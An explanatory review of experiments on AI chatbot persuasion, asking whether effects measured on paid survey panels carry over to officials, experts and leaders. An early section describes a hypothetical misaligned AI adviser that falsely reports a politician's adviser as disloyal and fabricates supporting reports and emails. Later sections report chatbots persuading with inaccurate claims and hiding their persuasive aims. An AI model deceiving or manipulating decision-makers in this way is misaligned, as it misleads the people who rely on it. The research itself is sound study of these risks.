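# Whether AI persuasion effects measured on the general public carry over to officials, experts and leaders

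## What the question asks and how persuasion is measured

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. The AI is usually a chatbot built on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text and can converse in writing on almost any subject. Since 2023, researchers have run many experiments in which a chatbot argues for a political position and participants rate their agreement with that position before and after the conversation. A conversation of about ten minutes often moves the average rating by around ten points on a 100-point scale.

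Most of the people giving those answers are paid to take surveys. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The 12,988 participants in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) came from the same site. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) also used Prolific for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, in which chatbots, champion debaters and professional fundraisers tried to persuade 6,923 people.

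Many of the harms people fear from AI persuasion would come from persuading a minister, a regulator, a general or a chief executive rather than the general public. Google DeepMind (2025), in the third version of its rules for handling severe risks from its models, added a threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in "high stakes contexts". The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a busy politician whose AI system has a long record of good advice and then falsely reports that a longtime adviser is disloyal. A think-tank report and many emails from constituents seem to confirm it, because AI helped produce those too. Another essay, *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, argues that winning over the head of one AI company could be enough. The question is whether the survey results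 transfer to such people, meaning whether an effect measured in one population also holds, at a known size, in another.

### The two populations

The mass public means ordinary adults, who in studies are usually paid members of online survey panels. An elite decision-maker is someone whose position gives them unusual influence over a collective decision. *How to Make Elite Experiments Work in International Relations* (Dietrich, Hardt and Swedlund, 2021) defines elites more narrowly, as people who hold top positions, rank highest in their branch of authority and exercise significant influence over social and political change. That definition covers an ambassador or a prime minister, but it is too narrow for questions about persuasion because it leaves out people such as an epidemiologist whose estimate the prime minister repeats on television.

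Three kinds of elite need separate treatment, because researchers reach them in different ways and measure different things.

- **Elected officials** owe their jobs to voters. Their addresses are public, so researchers can write to large numbers of them and count the replies, as well as surveying those who agree to answer.
- **Appointed officials and advisers** answer to a minister, a board or a head of state, and often draft the options from which others choose. Generals and most chief executives belong here, since someone appoints them.
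- **Subject experts**, such as physicians, may hold no office at all. Their judgments often have a right answer that researchers can check, a diagnosis or a forecast, so experiments on experts tend to measure accuracy where experiments on politicians measure opinion.

A physician's decision to revise a diagnosis after reading AI advice is weak evidence of how a senator with a voting record to defend would respond to AI persuasion. Direct evidence about top leaders may be unobtainable. Dietrich and colleagues concede that researchers often cannot reach presidents and prime ministers, and suggest studying advisers, diplomats, cabinet members and senior officers as proxies.

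### How a persuasion experiment works

A 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues used a typical design. Each participant passed a short writing test, received a randomly chosen political issue and rated their agreement with a position on it from 0 to 100. A computer then assigned some participants to a conversation of two to ten turns with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and others to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards everyone answered the same questions again.

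Researchers assign people to groups at random because people who choose to argue with a chatbot about immigration probably differ from people who don't. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the conversation, including traits nobody measured. The control group shows how much opinions would have changed anyway, for example because of the day's news or second thoughts on seeing a question twice. In their 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had the control group chat with ChatGPT about a neutral topic, so that both groups talked to an AI.

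The average treatment effect is the mean outcome of the people who got the message or conversation, minus the mean outcome of the control group. An effect of eight points could mean that everyone moved by eight points, or that one person in ten moved by eighty and the rest did not move. This distinction matters a great deal in a cabinet of twenty, though it may not matter much in a survey of thousands.

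A survey experiment is a randomised test inside a questionnaire that participants have agreed to complete. A field experiment is a randomised test conducted where the behaviour normally happens, such as in a legislator's inbox. A paired experiment gives the same randomised test to samples of elites and the general public, and is the most direct way to study whether effects on the public carry over to elites.

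Comparing results across these designs is hard because researchers report effects in different units. In an invented example, 2,000 adults in two groups of 1,000 rate the statement "The city should close its centre to private cars". Both groups start with an average of 45, and 580 people in each group score below the midpoint of 50 and count as opponents. The standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of the answers, is 25 points. One group talks to a chatbot that argues for the closure, and its average rises to 54. The control group's average rises to 46 without those arguments. Afterwards, 570 people in the first group and 440 in the control group favour the closure.

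| Way of reporting | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change on the scale | 54 − 46 | 8 pp |
| Standard deviations | 8 ÷ 25 | 0.32 SD |
| Share of everyone now in favour | 57% − 44% | 13 pp |
| Opponents who switched, against the control group | 30% − 10% | 20 pp |
| Opponents who switched, with no comparison | 174 of 580 | 30% |

All five rows describe the same conversations. The abbreviation pp stands for percentage point, which can mean one point on a 0–100 scale or the difference between two shares such as 40% and 41%. It is not always clear from a report which meaning applies.

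Now suppose that 2,000 transport officials go through the same experiment and also move by 8 points. They start at 25, and their SD is only 12 because they made up their minds long ago and largely agree with each other. The effect is 0.67 SD, and if their answers follow a bell curve, the share in favour rises from about 2 percent to about 8 percent. The officials are therefore as persuadable as the public when the effect is measured in points, twice as persuadable when it is measured in SDs, and less than half as persuadable when it is measured by the gain in the share in favour.

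The same problem affects persistence, the share of an initial effect still present at a later measurement (decay is the share lost). In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents, and surveyed participants again five weeks later. On an index of three policy questions, each with a five-point scale, the effect fell from 0.363 to 0.206 points, so 57 percent persisted. On the tuition question alone, the chatbot raised support by about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 at the follow-up, so under 40 percent persisted. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the index includes two other questions, but they give rather different impressions of how long the chatbot's influence lasts.

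A popular way to measure persuasion is to ask people how persuasive they find a message. This is easy but best avoided. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for basing a 2024 risk rating mainly on such judgments, which earlier research had found rarely match actual changes of opinion.

### From message to decision

A change of opinion is one step in a longer sequence. The target has to receive the message and attend to it, which is exposure. Then the target's opinion has to change, the change has to last until the decision comes up, the person has to act on it, and the act has to count for something in the outcome. As a rough formula:

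influence on the decision = exposure × change of opinion × persistence × action × weight

Multiplying is a simplification, since people who seek out a message may also be easier to persuade, but it shows how losses compound. If officials had half the public's rate on each of the first four links, an attempt to persuade one official would achieve a sixteenth as much as an attempt to persuade one citizen, before accounting for weight. Yet an official with one of nine votes on a board has a million times the weight of a citizen with one of nine million votes in a referendum. But a chatbot can talk to a great many citizens at once, and the board has only nine members.

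Survey experiments pay people to take part, so they don't measure how many would engage with a persuasive message otherwise. Chen and colleagues tried to estimate this outside surveys. They ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to chat with their bot. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, 73 wrote at least two messages, under one percent. They also asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much the effect of a persuasive video in a survey would shrink if the video ran as a YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip. The median guess was that 14 percent of the effect would remain, but guesses ranged from 1 to 60 percent, so even the specialists had little idea. These results don't carry over neatly to officials, because an aide may throw away a lobbying letter unread while the official asks a chatbot for a briefing every morning.

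How long a persuasive effect needs to last depends on when the person will decide. A vote may come tomorrow or next spring, and decay that would make a long campaign fail doesn't matter if the person decides within hours.

Stated outcomes, meaning what participants say they think or would do, can differ from behavioural outcomes, meaning what they actually do, such as signing, paying or voting. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a donation decision after discussing it with a chatbot, another person or nobody. They judged the chatbots more convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three conditions. Officials have further reasons not to act on their opinions, since a legislator can change her mind about a bill and still vote with her party.

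Transfer can fail at any of these links, so a single ratio of elite effect to public effect cannot show whether persuasion carries over. A paired experiment usually measures that ratio only for changes of opinion. Officials' opinions could shift as much as the public's in the experiment, yet the message could have no influence on actual decisions because aides keep it from reaching the officials. An official whose opinion shifts only a fifth as much could still be influenced considerably by consulting the same system every day.

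### Why elites might move less, or more

Knowledge is the most obvious reason to expect weaker effects. Chatbots appear to persuade largely by supplying facts, and a person who already has the facts learns less. Knowledge would then be a moderator, a characteristic of the person or setting that makes an effect larger or smaller. The 2026 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues provide tentative evidence of this. The chatbots' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 percentage points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. But this lead doesn't measure the chatbots' whole effect, and the better-informed members of a survey panel are still very different from someone who has run a ministry.

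Officials have also often defended their views in public, which makes it harder to back down, and they have staff who can check a claim before it reaches them. Dietrich and colleagues point out that elected politicians depend on re-election, ambassadors negotiate within instructions from their capitals, and heads of charities have to consider their donors. These forms of accountability probably affect what leaders do more than what they think, so a questionnaire could miss them entirely.

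One argument for equal or stronger effects is that officials have ordinary human minds. Bram (2025), in *Elitism versus Populism*, ran five experiments with local politicians, state legislators and members of the public and found little difference between them in undemocratic attitudes. This finding concerns what people believe, not how easily they change their minds, so it makes similar persuasion effects only somewhat more plausible. Dietrich and colleagues cite work suggesting that elites may predict events no better than non-experts, and they warn of the consequences of overconfidence. Their review also describes decision-makers who simplify because they have more information than they can handle. Time pressure would make this worse. Elites also seem more responsive than the public to some cues. In one study the review cites, approval from other countries moved American foreign policy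 elites more than it moved the American public.

Heavy use of AI may matter most, because it affects exposure and persistence as well as opinion. In January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that xAI's chatbot Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* cites this announcement and argues that officials will have strong incentives to believe an adviser that keeps being right. The argument is about future systems and rests on a scenario, not on data. It does fit Dietrich and colleagues' finding that experience teaches leaders to pick rules of thumb suited to their circumstances. A rule such as "trust the source that was right last time" would protect an official against a stranger's letter but leave them open to persuasion by a familiar assistant.

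Some researchers test this cheaply by asking ordinary people to play the official. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), online participants act as city managers who make a forecast, receive advice from an AI system or a human expert, and then revise the forecast. This design can show how people combine sources of advice, but an earlier study that Dietrich and colleagues describe suggests that the participants are poor substitutes for real city managers. When members of the public in that study played leaders deciding on the use of force, the hawks among them became more hawkish and the doves more dovish.

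## AI conversations with British adults and with voters in three countries

Measuring how far AI persuasion carries over to officials requires a figure for ordinary adults. The best-supported one comes from three British experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between December 2024 and May 2025 and published in *Science* in December 2025. Their total of 76,977 participants is a count of responses from 42,357 separate Prolific accounts, since many people took part in more than one experiment.

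The experiments used 19 models and 707 issue positions covering most of British politics, from taxation to national security. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

On average, opinion moved 9.4 points further after a conversation with the chatbot than it did in the control group. Among people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position, the difference was 15.2 points. The effect was larger for them partly because people who already agreed had less room to move. Someone who starts at 85 on a 100-point scale can rise by at most 15 points.

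Some participants read a 200-word message from the AI instead of chatting with it. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6. The paper reports these gains as 41 and 52 percent, although 2.9 is 48 percent of 6.1. It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the back-and-forth itself, because a chatbot almost certainly writes far more than 200 words over seven turns. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that drawing people into an exchange was not clearly more persuasive than showing them a generic message. The British study is much larger, so the advantage it found for conversation is probably real.

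### What made one chatbot more persuasive than another

The weakest model, Qwen1.5-0.5B, moved opinion by 1.2 points, which may have been due to chance. The most persuasive, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved it by 11.8. The amount of computation used in training explains part of this range. Across all the models, each tenfold increase came with about 1.6 more points.

Among the commercial models, though, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3-beta, which had effects of 10.5 and 9.1 points and are both probably much larger. It also beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. Those two versions are probably the same size and differ in their post-training, the training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text. On the researchers' curve,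 a hundredfold increase in computation would add only 3.2 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also post-trained models themselves. Teaching models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations gained almost nothing. They had more success with a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the reader's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This added 2.3 points on average for two open models from Meta, but only 0.6 points for the commercial models. The smaller Meta model, Llama 3.1-8B, went from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 GPT-4o. Models that small can run on a laptop, so persuasion of this strength does not require a large company's resources.

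Personalizing the messages made them only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial rating and written reasons, and in some versions also details such as age, party and education. This added 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than one point. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) had already found no significant benefit from tailoring GPT-4's messages to the reader. Both studies used thin profiles, however. Someone trying to persuade a particular minister could draw on twenty years of speeches and votes, and neither study tested personalization with that much information.

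The chatbots' instructions mattered more than the profiles. Each chatbot received one of eight instructions. The most effective, to concentrate on facts and evidence, produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing (drawing out a person's views at length before arguing) and moral reframing (arguing from the person's own values) have a good reputation among campaigners, but both did worse than the simple instruction.

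### Facts, true and false

To see why the factual approach worked, the researchers used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims in every conversation. Its counts largely matched those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. Instructions that produced more claims also tended to produce more persuasion, and each extra claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points. Differences in the number of claims account for 44 percent of the variation in effects across all the chatbot versions tested.

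This supports the idea that chatbots persuade by supplying information, but there were only eight instructions, and the plausible range for the correlation runs from 0.09 to 0.99. An instruction to use facts also changes a chatbot's tone and the order of its arguments, so something other than the number of claims may explain the correlation.

Claims were less accurate when the models made more of them. A version of GPT-4o with web search scored each claim for accuracy from 0 to 100, and 81 percent scored above 50. The March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information and fewer than ten otherwise. Its share of accurate claims was 62 percent with that instruction and 78 percent without it.

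Inventing facts does not seem to be what persuades people. A large Llama model told to use fabricated information was no more persuasive than without that instruction. That test was weak, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Participants in these experiments also had little chance of catching an error. A specialist who recognises one false figure may well discount the rest of the argument, so the tactic that works best on a survey panel could backfire with an expert.

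Finally, the researchers estimated how persuasive a chatbot could be under the most favourable conditions. They used a machine-learning model to pick out the 500 conversations whose combination of model, instructions, training and personalisation looked most persuasive. The effect in those conversations was 15.9 points overall and 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. The chatbots made 22.5 claims per conversation, four times the average, and 30 percent of them were inaccurate.

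### Voters choosing between candidates

British participants mostly discussed policies, many of which they may never have thought about. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tried to change people's preferences between the leading candidates in a national election, which should be harder. They ran experiments on the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, as well as one on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

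In the candidate experiments, some participants talked to a chatbot that favoured one candidate and the rest to a chatbot that favoured the rival. There was no neutral control group. Everyone then placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for one candidate) to 100 (strongly for the other). The effect is the gap between the two groups' ratings.

| Experiment | Participants | Gap between opposing chatbots (points) | Gap when the chatbots avoided facts |
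|---|---|---|---|
| US presidential election | 2,306 | 2.9 | not tested |
| Canadian federal election | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Polish presidential election | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 |
| Massachusetts measure, people without strong views | 193 | 22.7 | not tested |

The gap between the two chatbots' participants combines shifts in opposite directions, so it overstates the effect of either chatbot alone. Each chatbot moved its own participants about 5 points from their starting position in Canada and Poland, and only about 1.5 points in the US. The British figure of 9.4 points measures a shift in one direction against a control group. Although both studies report a figure of about ten points, a chatbot in the Canadian election moved people roughly half as far as one discussing British policy.

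David Rand, one of the senior researchers on both studies, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect" but was substantially larger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. In the American experiment, the share of participants who said they would vote for Kamala Harris was 3.1 points higher after talking to a pro-Harris chatbot than after talking to a pro-Trump one. The equivalent figures in Canada, also based on stated intentions, were 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre.

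Americans were much harder to move partly because half of their conversations were about the candidates' personalities, while the Canadian and Polish ones were about policy. The regression results imply a gap of about 1.9 points for the American conversations about personality and 3.8 for those about policy, which is still well short of the 10 points in Canada and Poland.

The rest may depend on how settled people's views were. A statistical model based mainly on each person's initial rating accounts for 94 percent of the variation in final ratings in the US, and about 79 percent in Canada and Poland. By late 2024, few Americans probably had much left to learn about Donald Trump. The largest gap was on the Massachusetts measure, about which many people had probably heard few arguments. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the experiments also differed in their AI models,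 dates and countries. If it is right, officials should be harder to persuade on questions they have worked on for years than on matters that are new to them.

Lin and colleagues also tested the role of facts more directly than the British study did. They told some of the Canadian and Polish chatbots not to use facts or evidence, and the gap fell by more than half in Canada and by more than three quarters in Poland. But this ban may have made the chatbots worse at conversation generally, since it would be hard to argue for a candidate's economic policy without mentioning a fact about the economy.

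According to the supplementary methods, the researchers told participants in the US experiment that the AI was neutral and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. They disclosed the instruction to persuade only at the end. The US result therefore applies best to someone who believes they are consulting an impartial source, such as an official using an office assistant. Someone who knows that the chatbot belongs to a lobbyist might respond differently. A summary by Nature Asia conflicts with the supplementary methods, describing the participants as aware that the AI would try to persuade them.

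### What remained after a month

Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants from their first experiment again one month later. That experiment included two conversations, the first about one of ten issues and the second about an issue from a much wider set. The results below are for GPT-4o and include only people who answered both surveys.

| Treatment | At once (points) | One month later | Share remaining |
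|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, ten issues | 8.8 | 3.2 | 36% |
| Conversation, wider set of issues | 9.0 | 3.8 | 42% |
| 200-word message, ten issues | 6.1 | 3.0 | 50% |

A month after the nine-minute chat, most of the effect had gone, but the remaining shift of three or four points is still considerable. The written message began almost three points behind the conversation, and a month later the two were practically level, though the estimates are imprecise enough that the conversation might still have been ahead by a point or so. The extra persuasion from talking to the chatbot seems to have faded fastest. For a decision some weeks away, a short AI-written memo might persuade people nearly as much as a conversation.

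Lin and colleagues followed up with participants in the American election experiment more than a month after the conversations, and 84 percent returned. About a third of the immediate change in their views remained. If everyone who did not return had gone back to their original view, the figure would be a quarter.

This method's weakness is that it counts every change between the first and second ratings, including changes unrelated to the chatbot's arguments. A simpler approach, which random assignment allows, is to compare the two groups again at the follow-up. On that comparison, about 26 percent of the original gap remained, which is less than one point on the scale and too small to distinguish from zero. Lin and colleagues argue that the simple comparison has little power to detect a small effect that has already shrunk, and their simulations support this. Still, the American data are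 weak evidence that any of the effect lasted.

People who remembered some of the conversation did not keep significantly more of their change than people who remembered none of it. Attention to election news also made no clear difference to how much of the change in candidate preference lasted.

Beliefs about conspiracy theories seem to behave differently. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that conversations with a chatbot weakened such beliefs and that the reduction had not faded two months later. One possible reason is that a conspiracy theory makes factual claims, and a person who has seen a good rebuttal has no particular reason to forget it, whereas people hear new arguments from both sides about taxes or candidates every week. Officials make both kinds of judgment, so a corrected belief about whether a programme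 works may last longer than a changed preference about whether to fund it.

### Newer models and campaign advertisements

The two 2025 studies don't measure what current AI systems can do. The most advanced models in the British study were GPT-4.5 and Grok-3-beta, and none of the twelve models in the election experiments was more advanced than those two. The Canadian chatbots ran on GPT, DeepSeek and Llama models, and the main Polish version ran on GPT and DeepSeek.

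*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* reports two experiments with a total of 19,145 participants. The first, in August 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. The second, in November 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Developers have since released successors to all of these models, so even these results are about a year behind the technology.

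The August experiment compared the chatbots with campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. It measured the share of people who took the side the message argued for, so its results are in percentage points, not the scale points used in the British study. The chatbots raised support for lower tuition fees for undocumented immigrants by 20.3 percentage points, and the advertisement raised it by 13.5. The chatbots raised opposition to a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for the advertisement. A technical fault had replaced that advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers took its effect from their earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the samples.

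So the chatbots beat the advertisements, but they also had far more time. The median chatbot wrote 614 words in the August experiment.

Newer models appear to persuade better. Chen, Kalla and colleagues had found a gain of about 13 percentage points on the same tuition question with the older Claude 3.5, which did no better than advertisements. With Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was 22.4 points. The samples were not identical, so the difference is only a rough guide to progress.

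In November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect, at 18.7 percentage points, followed by GPT-5 with 15.6, Gemini 3 with 14.7 and Grok 4 with 11.8. Some of the August figures were higher, but the task was different. In August each chatbot argued the same side to every participant, whereas in November it argued against the view the participant already held. The researchers measured opinions only immediately after the conversations, so the work doesn't show whether the effects of newer models last longer.

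The benchmark also tested the British study's instruction to use facts and evidence, and found no overall benefit. The instruction seems to have helped Claude and Grok slightly, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 percentage points under a plain instruction to 11.0. When another model rated the November conversations for ten strategies, heavier use of sources and numbers was unrelated to opinion change. Suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, was associated with the largest changes, but the cause could run the other way, since a chatbot may suggest action once the person has started to agree.

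Facts still matter. Chatbots given the plain instruction also used them, mixed with appeals to values. The Canadian and Polish results suggest that removing facts makes chatbots much less persuasive, while the benchmark suggests that adding more facts does not always help. This weakens the argument that knowledge will protect experts and officials, since knowledge may offer little protection against a good practical suggestion or an appeal to fairness.

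### Who took part, and who moved most

Hackenburg and colleagues call their British participants a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit. When they reweighted their main analyses to match the national census on age, sex and education, the results barely changed. This is reassuring about the British public but much less so about ministers or senior scientists, because reweighting cannot add people who are missing from the sample. Participants in the American election experiment came from Prolific and a similar service, CloudResearch Connect, and included 1,063 Democrats, 874 Republicans and 369 independents.

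None of these studies reports how the effect varies with political knowledge, the trait that would help most in predicting how officials respond. In their later experiments, the British researchers recorded each person's education, political knowledge, trust in AI and confidence in their own opinion, and gave the answers to the chatbots for personalisation. But none of their 170 supplementary tables breaks down the persuasive effect by those traits.

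They do argue that the small benefit of personalisation implies that people respond to messages in much the same way. It does imply that the most effective message varies little from person to person. But some people could still resist every message, and that is the possibility that matters for officials.

Lin and colleagues looked for susceptible groups with a causal forest, a machine-learning method that searches for the traits that best predict a large effect. They included around twenty traits, among them education, income, political interest and everyday use of AI. In Canada the best predictor was trust in AI, and people who trusted it more were persuaded more. In Poland it was age, and older people were persuaded less. The analysis was exploratory and the best predictor differed between the two countries, so these findings are tentative. Still, if trust in AI matters more than education,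 a well-educated official who relies on AI every day could be easier to persuade than a sceptical member of the public.

The evidence on strong prior views is mixed. The Massachusetts experiment compared people who began below 20 on the 100-point scale, and those who began above 80, with control groups. Strong opponents of legal psychedelics moved 14.8 points towards legalisation, and strong supporters moved 5.6 points against it. Each group had only about 50 to 100 people, so the true sizes of the effects are uncertain, but people with firm opinions clearly could be moved.

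The November benchmark has a similar imbalance. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 26.2 percentage points among opponents of the two policies and 11.8 among supporters, and the other three models showed the same pattern. Its researchers suggest several explanations, including the kind of conservative who joins Prolific. Officials with strong views might therefore respond quite differently depending on which side they are on. The British and election researchers do not list occupation among the traits for these analyses, so readers cannot identify any councillors or civil servants who took part.

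## Petitions and donations after talking to an AI

Nearly all the results so far are ratings on a scale or stated voting intentions, which people can change without effort. Acting takes time, effort or money, and most acts are all-or-nothing, so a shift in opinion changes what someone does only if it takes them past the point at which they would act. Suppose a conversation with a chatbot raises a woman's support for closing her city centre to cars from 45 to 54 out of 100. If she signs any petition she mildly favours, that may be enough to get her signature. But she might need to be at 90 before she would speak at a council meeting on a weekday evening, in which case the conversation makes no difference. She may also keep driving into town herself, out of habit after ten years.

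Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, pooled 47 experiments that strengthened people's intention to do something and then measured whether they did it. Intentions rose by 0.66 SD and behaviour by 0.36 SD, a little over half as much. An opinion about policy is further from action than an intention is, so a change in opinion probably carries over to behaviour even less.

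Some of the change in ratings might not reflect a change of opinion. Participants often guess what a study is about and may give the answer they think the researcher wants, which is called a demand effect. This seems to be a small problem online. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson repeated five political science experiments with over 12,000 participants, and telling a random selection of them what the experimenter hoped to find did not change the results. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* describes similar tests on Prolific, in which learning the hypothesis altered neither behaviour nor attitudes. However, these tests concerned the wish to please a researcher whom participants never meet. Participants may feel more pressure to agree with a polite conversation partner who has just spent ten minutes making a case.

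### Which conversations led people to sign

Two British experiments, run in September 2025 and March 2026, measured actions directly. The 14,779 participants, all Prolific users, gave 17,950 responses. Participants talked for two to ten turns with a chatbot about one of eight causes, such as proportional representation, facial recognition or the suffering of mother pigs. The chatbot had instructions to get them to sign a petition without revealing that aim. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.

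The petitions were real. A window opened inside the survey, and anyone who wanted to sign typed in a name and email address, which went to the petition's own website. The first experiment also gave people three other ways to act:

- They could donate some of a bonus of between 50p and £4 to the organisation behind the petition.
- They could do a dull clicking task that earned the organisation 3p per click, up to £3.
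- They could leave the money they had raised with the organisation or redirect it to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator.

The conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points. This can't be compared with the 9.4 points in the earlier British experiments, which were points on a scale, but it shows that a short conversation can get many people to do something they would not otherwise have done that day.

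The researchers then checked whether the conversations that changed attitudes were also the ones that changed behaviour, as would be expected if people acted because the chatbot had changed their opinion. They found no evidence of such a link. Supplying information, the approach that Hackenburg and colleagues had found best for changing opinions, again explained the effects on attitudes but not those on behaviour.

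The March experiment compared eight strategies aimed at action, including emotional appeals, a concrete plan for when and where to act, a series of growing commitments, and facts about what one person's contribution achieves. All eight produced more action than the strategy that was best at changing attitudes, and they differed little from one another.

One likely reason for the mismatch is that people can sign a petition without changing their minds. Many participants probably already opposed child poverty and the felling of trees, so the chatbot only had to get them to act on that view, and ratings taken before and after the conversation would show almost no change. The same could happen with officials. A legislator who already likes a colleague's bill may need only a well-timed prompt to add her name to it, and an experiment that measured only her opinion would not detect that effect.

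The missing correlation is weaker evidence than it first appears, because eight strategies with nearly the same effect on behaviour leave very little variation for attitudes to predict. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021), which drew on 317 studies comparing different versions of a message, found instead that a version's relative advantage was much the same for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The petition experiments are closer to the subject here because they used chatbots and political acts, but two experiments are too few to conclude that opinions and actions are unrelated. They do suggest that the size of an effect on opinion is a poor guide to the size of an effect on behaviour, in either direction.

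### AI against debaters and canvassers

The 2026 comparison of AI with human persuaders is the study most likely to mislead readers interested in elites, because it included world champion debaters and other experts. They took part only as persuaders, and the people they and the AI tried to persuade were ordinary Prolific users. The study therefore doesn't show how easily an AI could persuade a champion debater, even though it found the AI more persuasive than the debaters.

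Hackenburg and colleagues collected 18,978 conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three of their four experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions, such as whether to raise the state pension age or back a peace deal in which Ukraine gives up territory. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, were all instructed to persuade by giving information.

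The human persuaders included laypeople, tournament winners, debaters and canvassers. The laypeople were a cross-section of Prolific users, and the tournament winners were the best of 1,154 Prolific users who had competed over four rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They voted on which positions to argue, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held around 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

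| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Adding the two right-hand columns gives the AI's own effect, which was about 13 points in the first experiment. The researchers also estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two experiments. Even the most effective human, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI.

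Forty-three debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They used a tool that let them argue with the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their old conversations had shifted the other person's view, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they used about 50% more facts per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which may have been chance.

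Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages made much more difference. In the first experiment, the debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The researchers then held the AI to the debaters' pace and to messages of about 51 words. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, plus or minus about 1.7 points. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, although they found it more human.

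The AI's lead over the best humans seems to come mostly from how much information it can deliver in a given time. Even the slowed-down AI moved opinion by nearly ten points, about as much as the debaters did. An official who sees only an aide's two-line summary of an AI's case would miss most of the extra information. One who questions an AI assistant for an hour would get all of it but could still be misled, because some models were far less accurate than the human persuaders, though others were more accurate.

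Hackenburg and colleagues caution that although AI was more persuasive than strangers, it may not be more persuasive than people the audience already knows and trusts. For a minister, that person is usually a longtime adviser, and the experiments included no one comparable.

### What knowledge of the issue changed

The AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among better-informed participants, which is the result most relevant to elites. The lead was 7.0 points for people at the 25th percentile of issue knowledge and 5.4 for people at the 75th. Of the fourteen traits the researchers tested, only knowledge and starting opinion made a reliable difference after they corrected for multiple tests. Starting opinion mattered more. The lead was 8.7 points among people fairly opposed to the AI's position and 3.7 among those fairly favourable, partly because the favourable group had less room to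 move.

This doesn't mean that informed people are about a quarter harder for AI to persuade, since both the AI's effect and the humans' effect may change with knowledge. The paper's main text gives only the AI's lead over the humans, which is consistent with all three hypothetical cases below.

| If knowledge... | AI's effect, less to more informed | Humans' effect, less to more informed | AI's lead |
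|---|---|---|---|
| weakens both effects a little | 13.0 to 11.0 | 6.0 to 5.6 | 7.0 to 5.4 |
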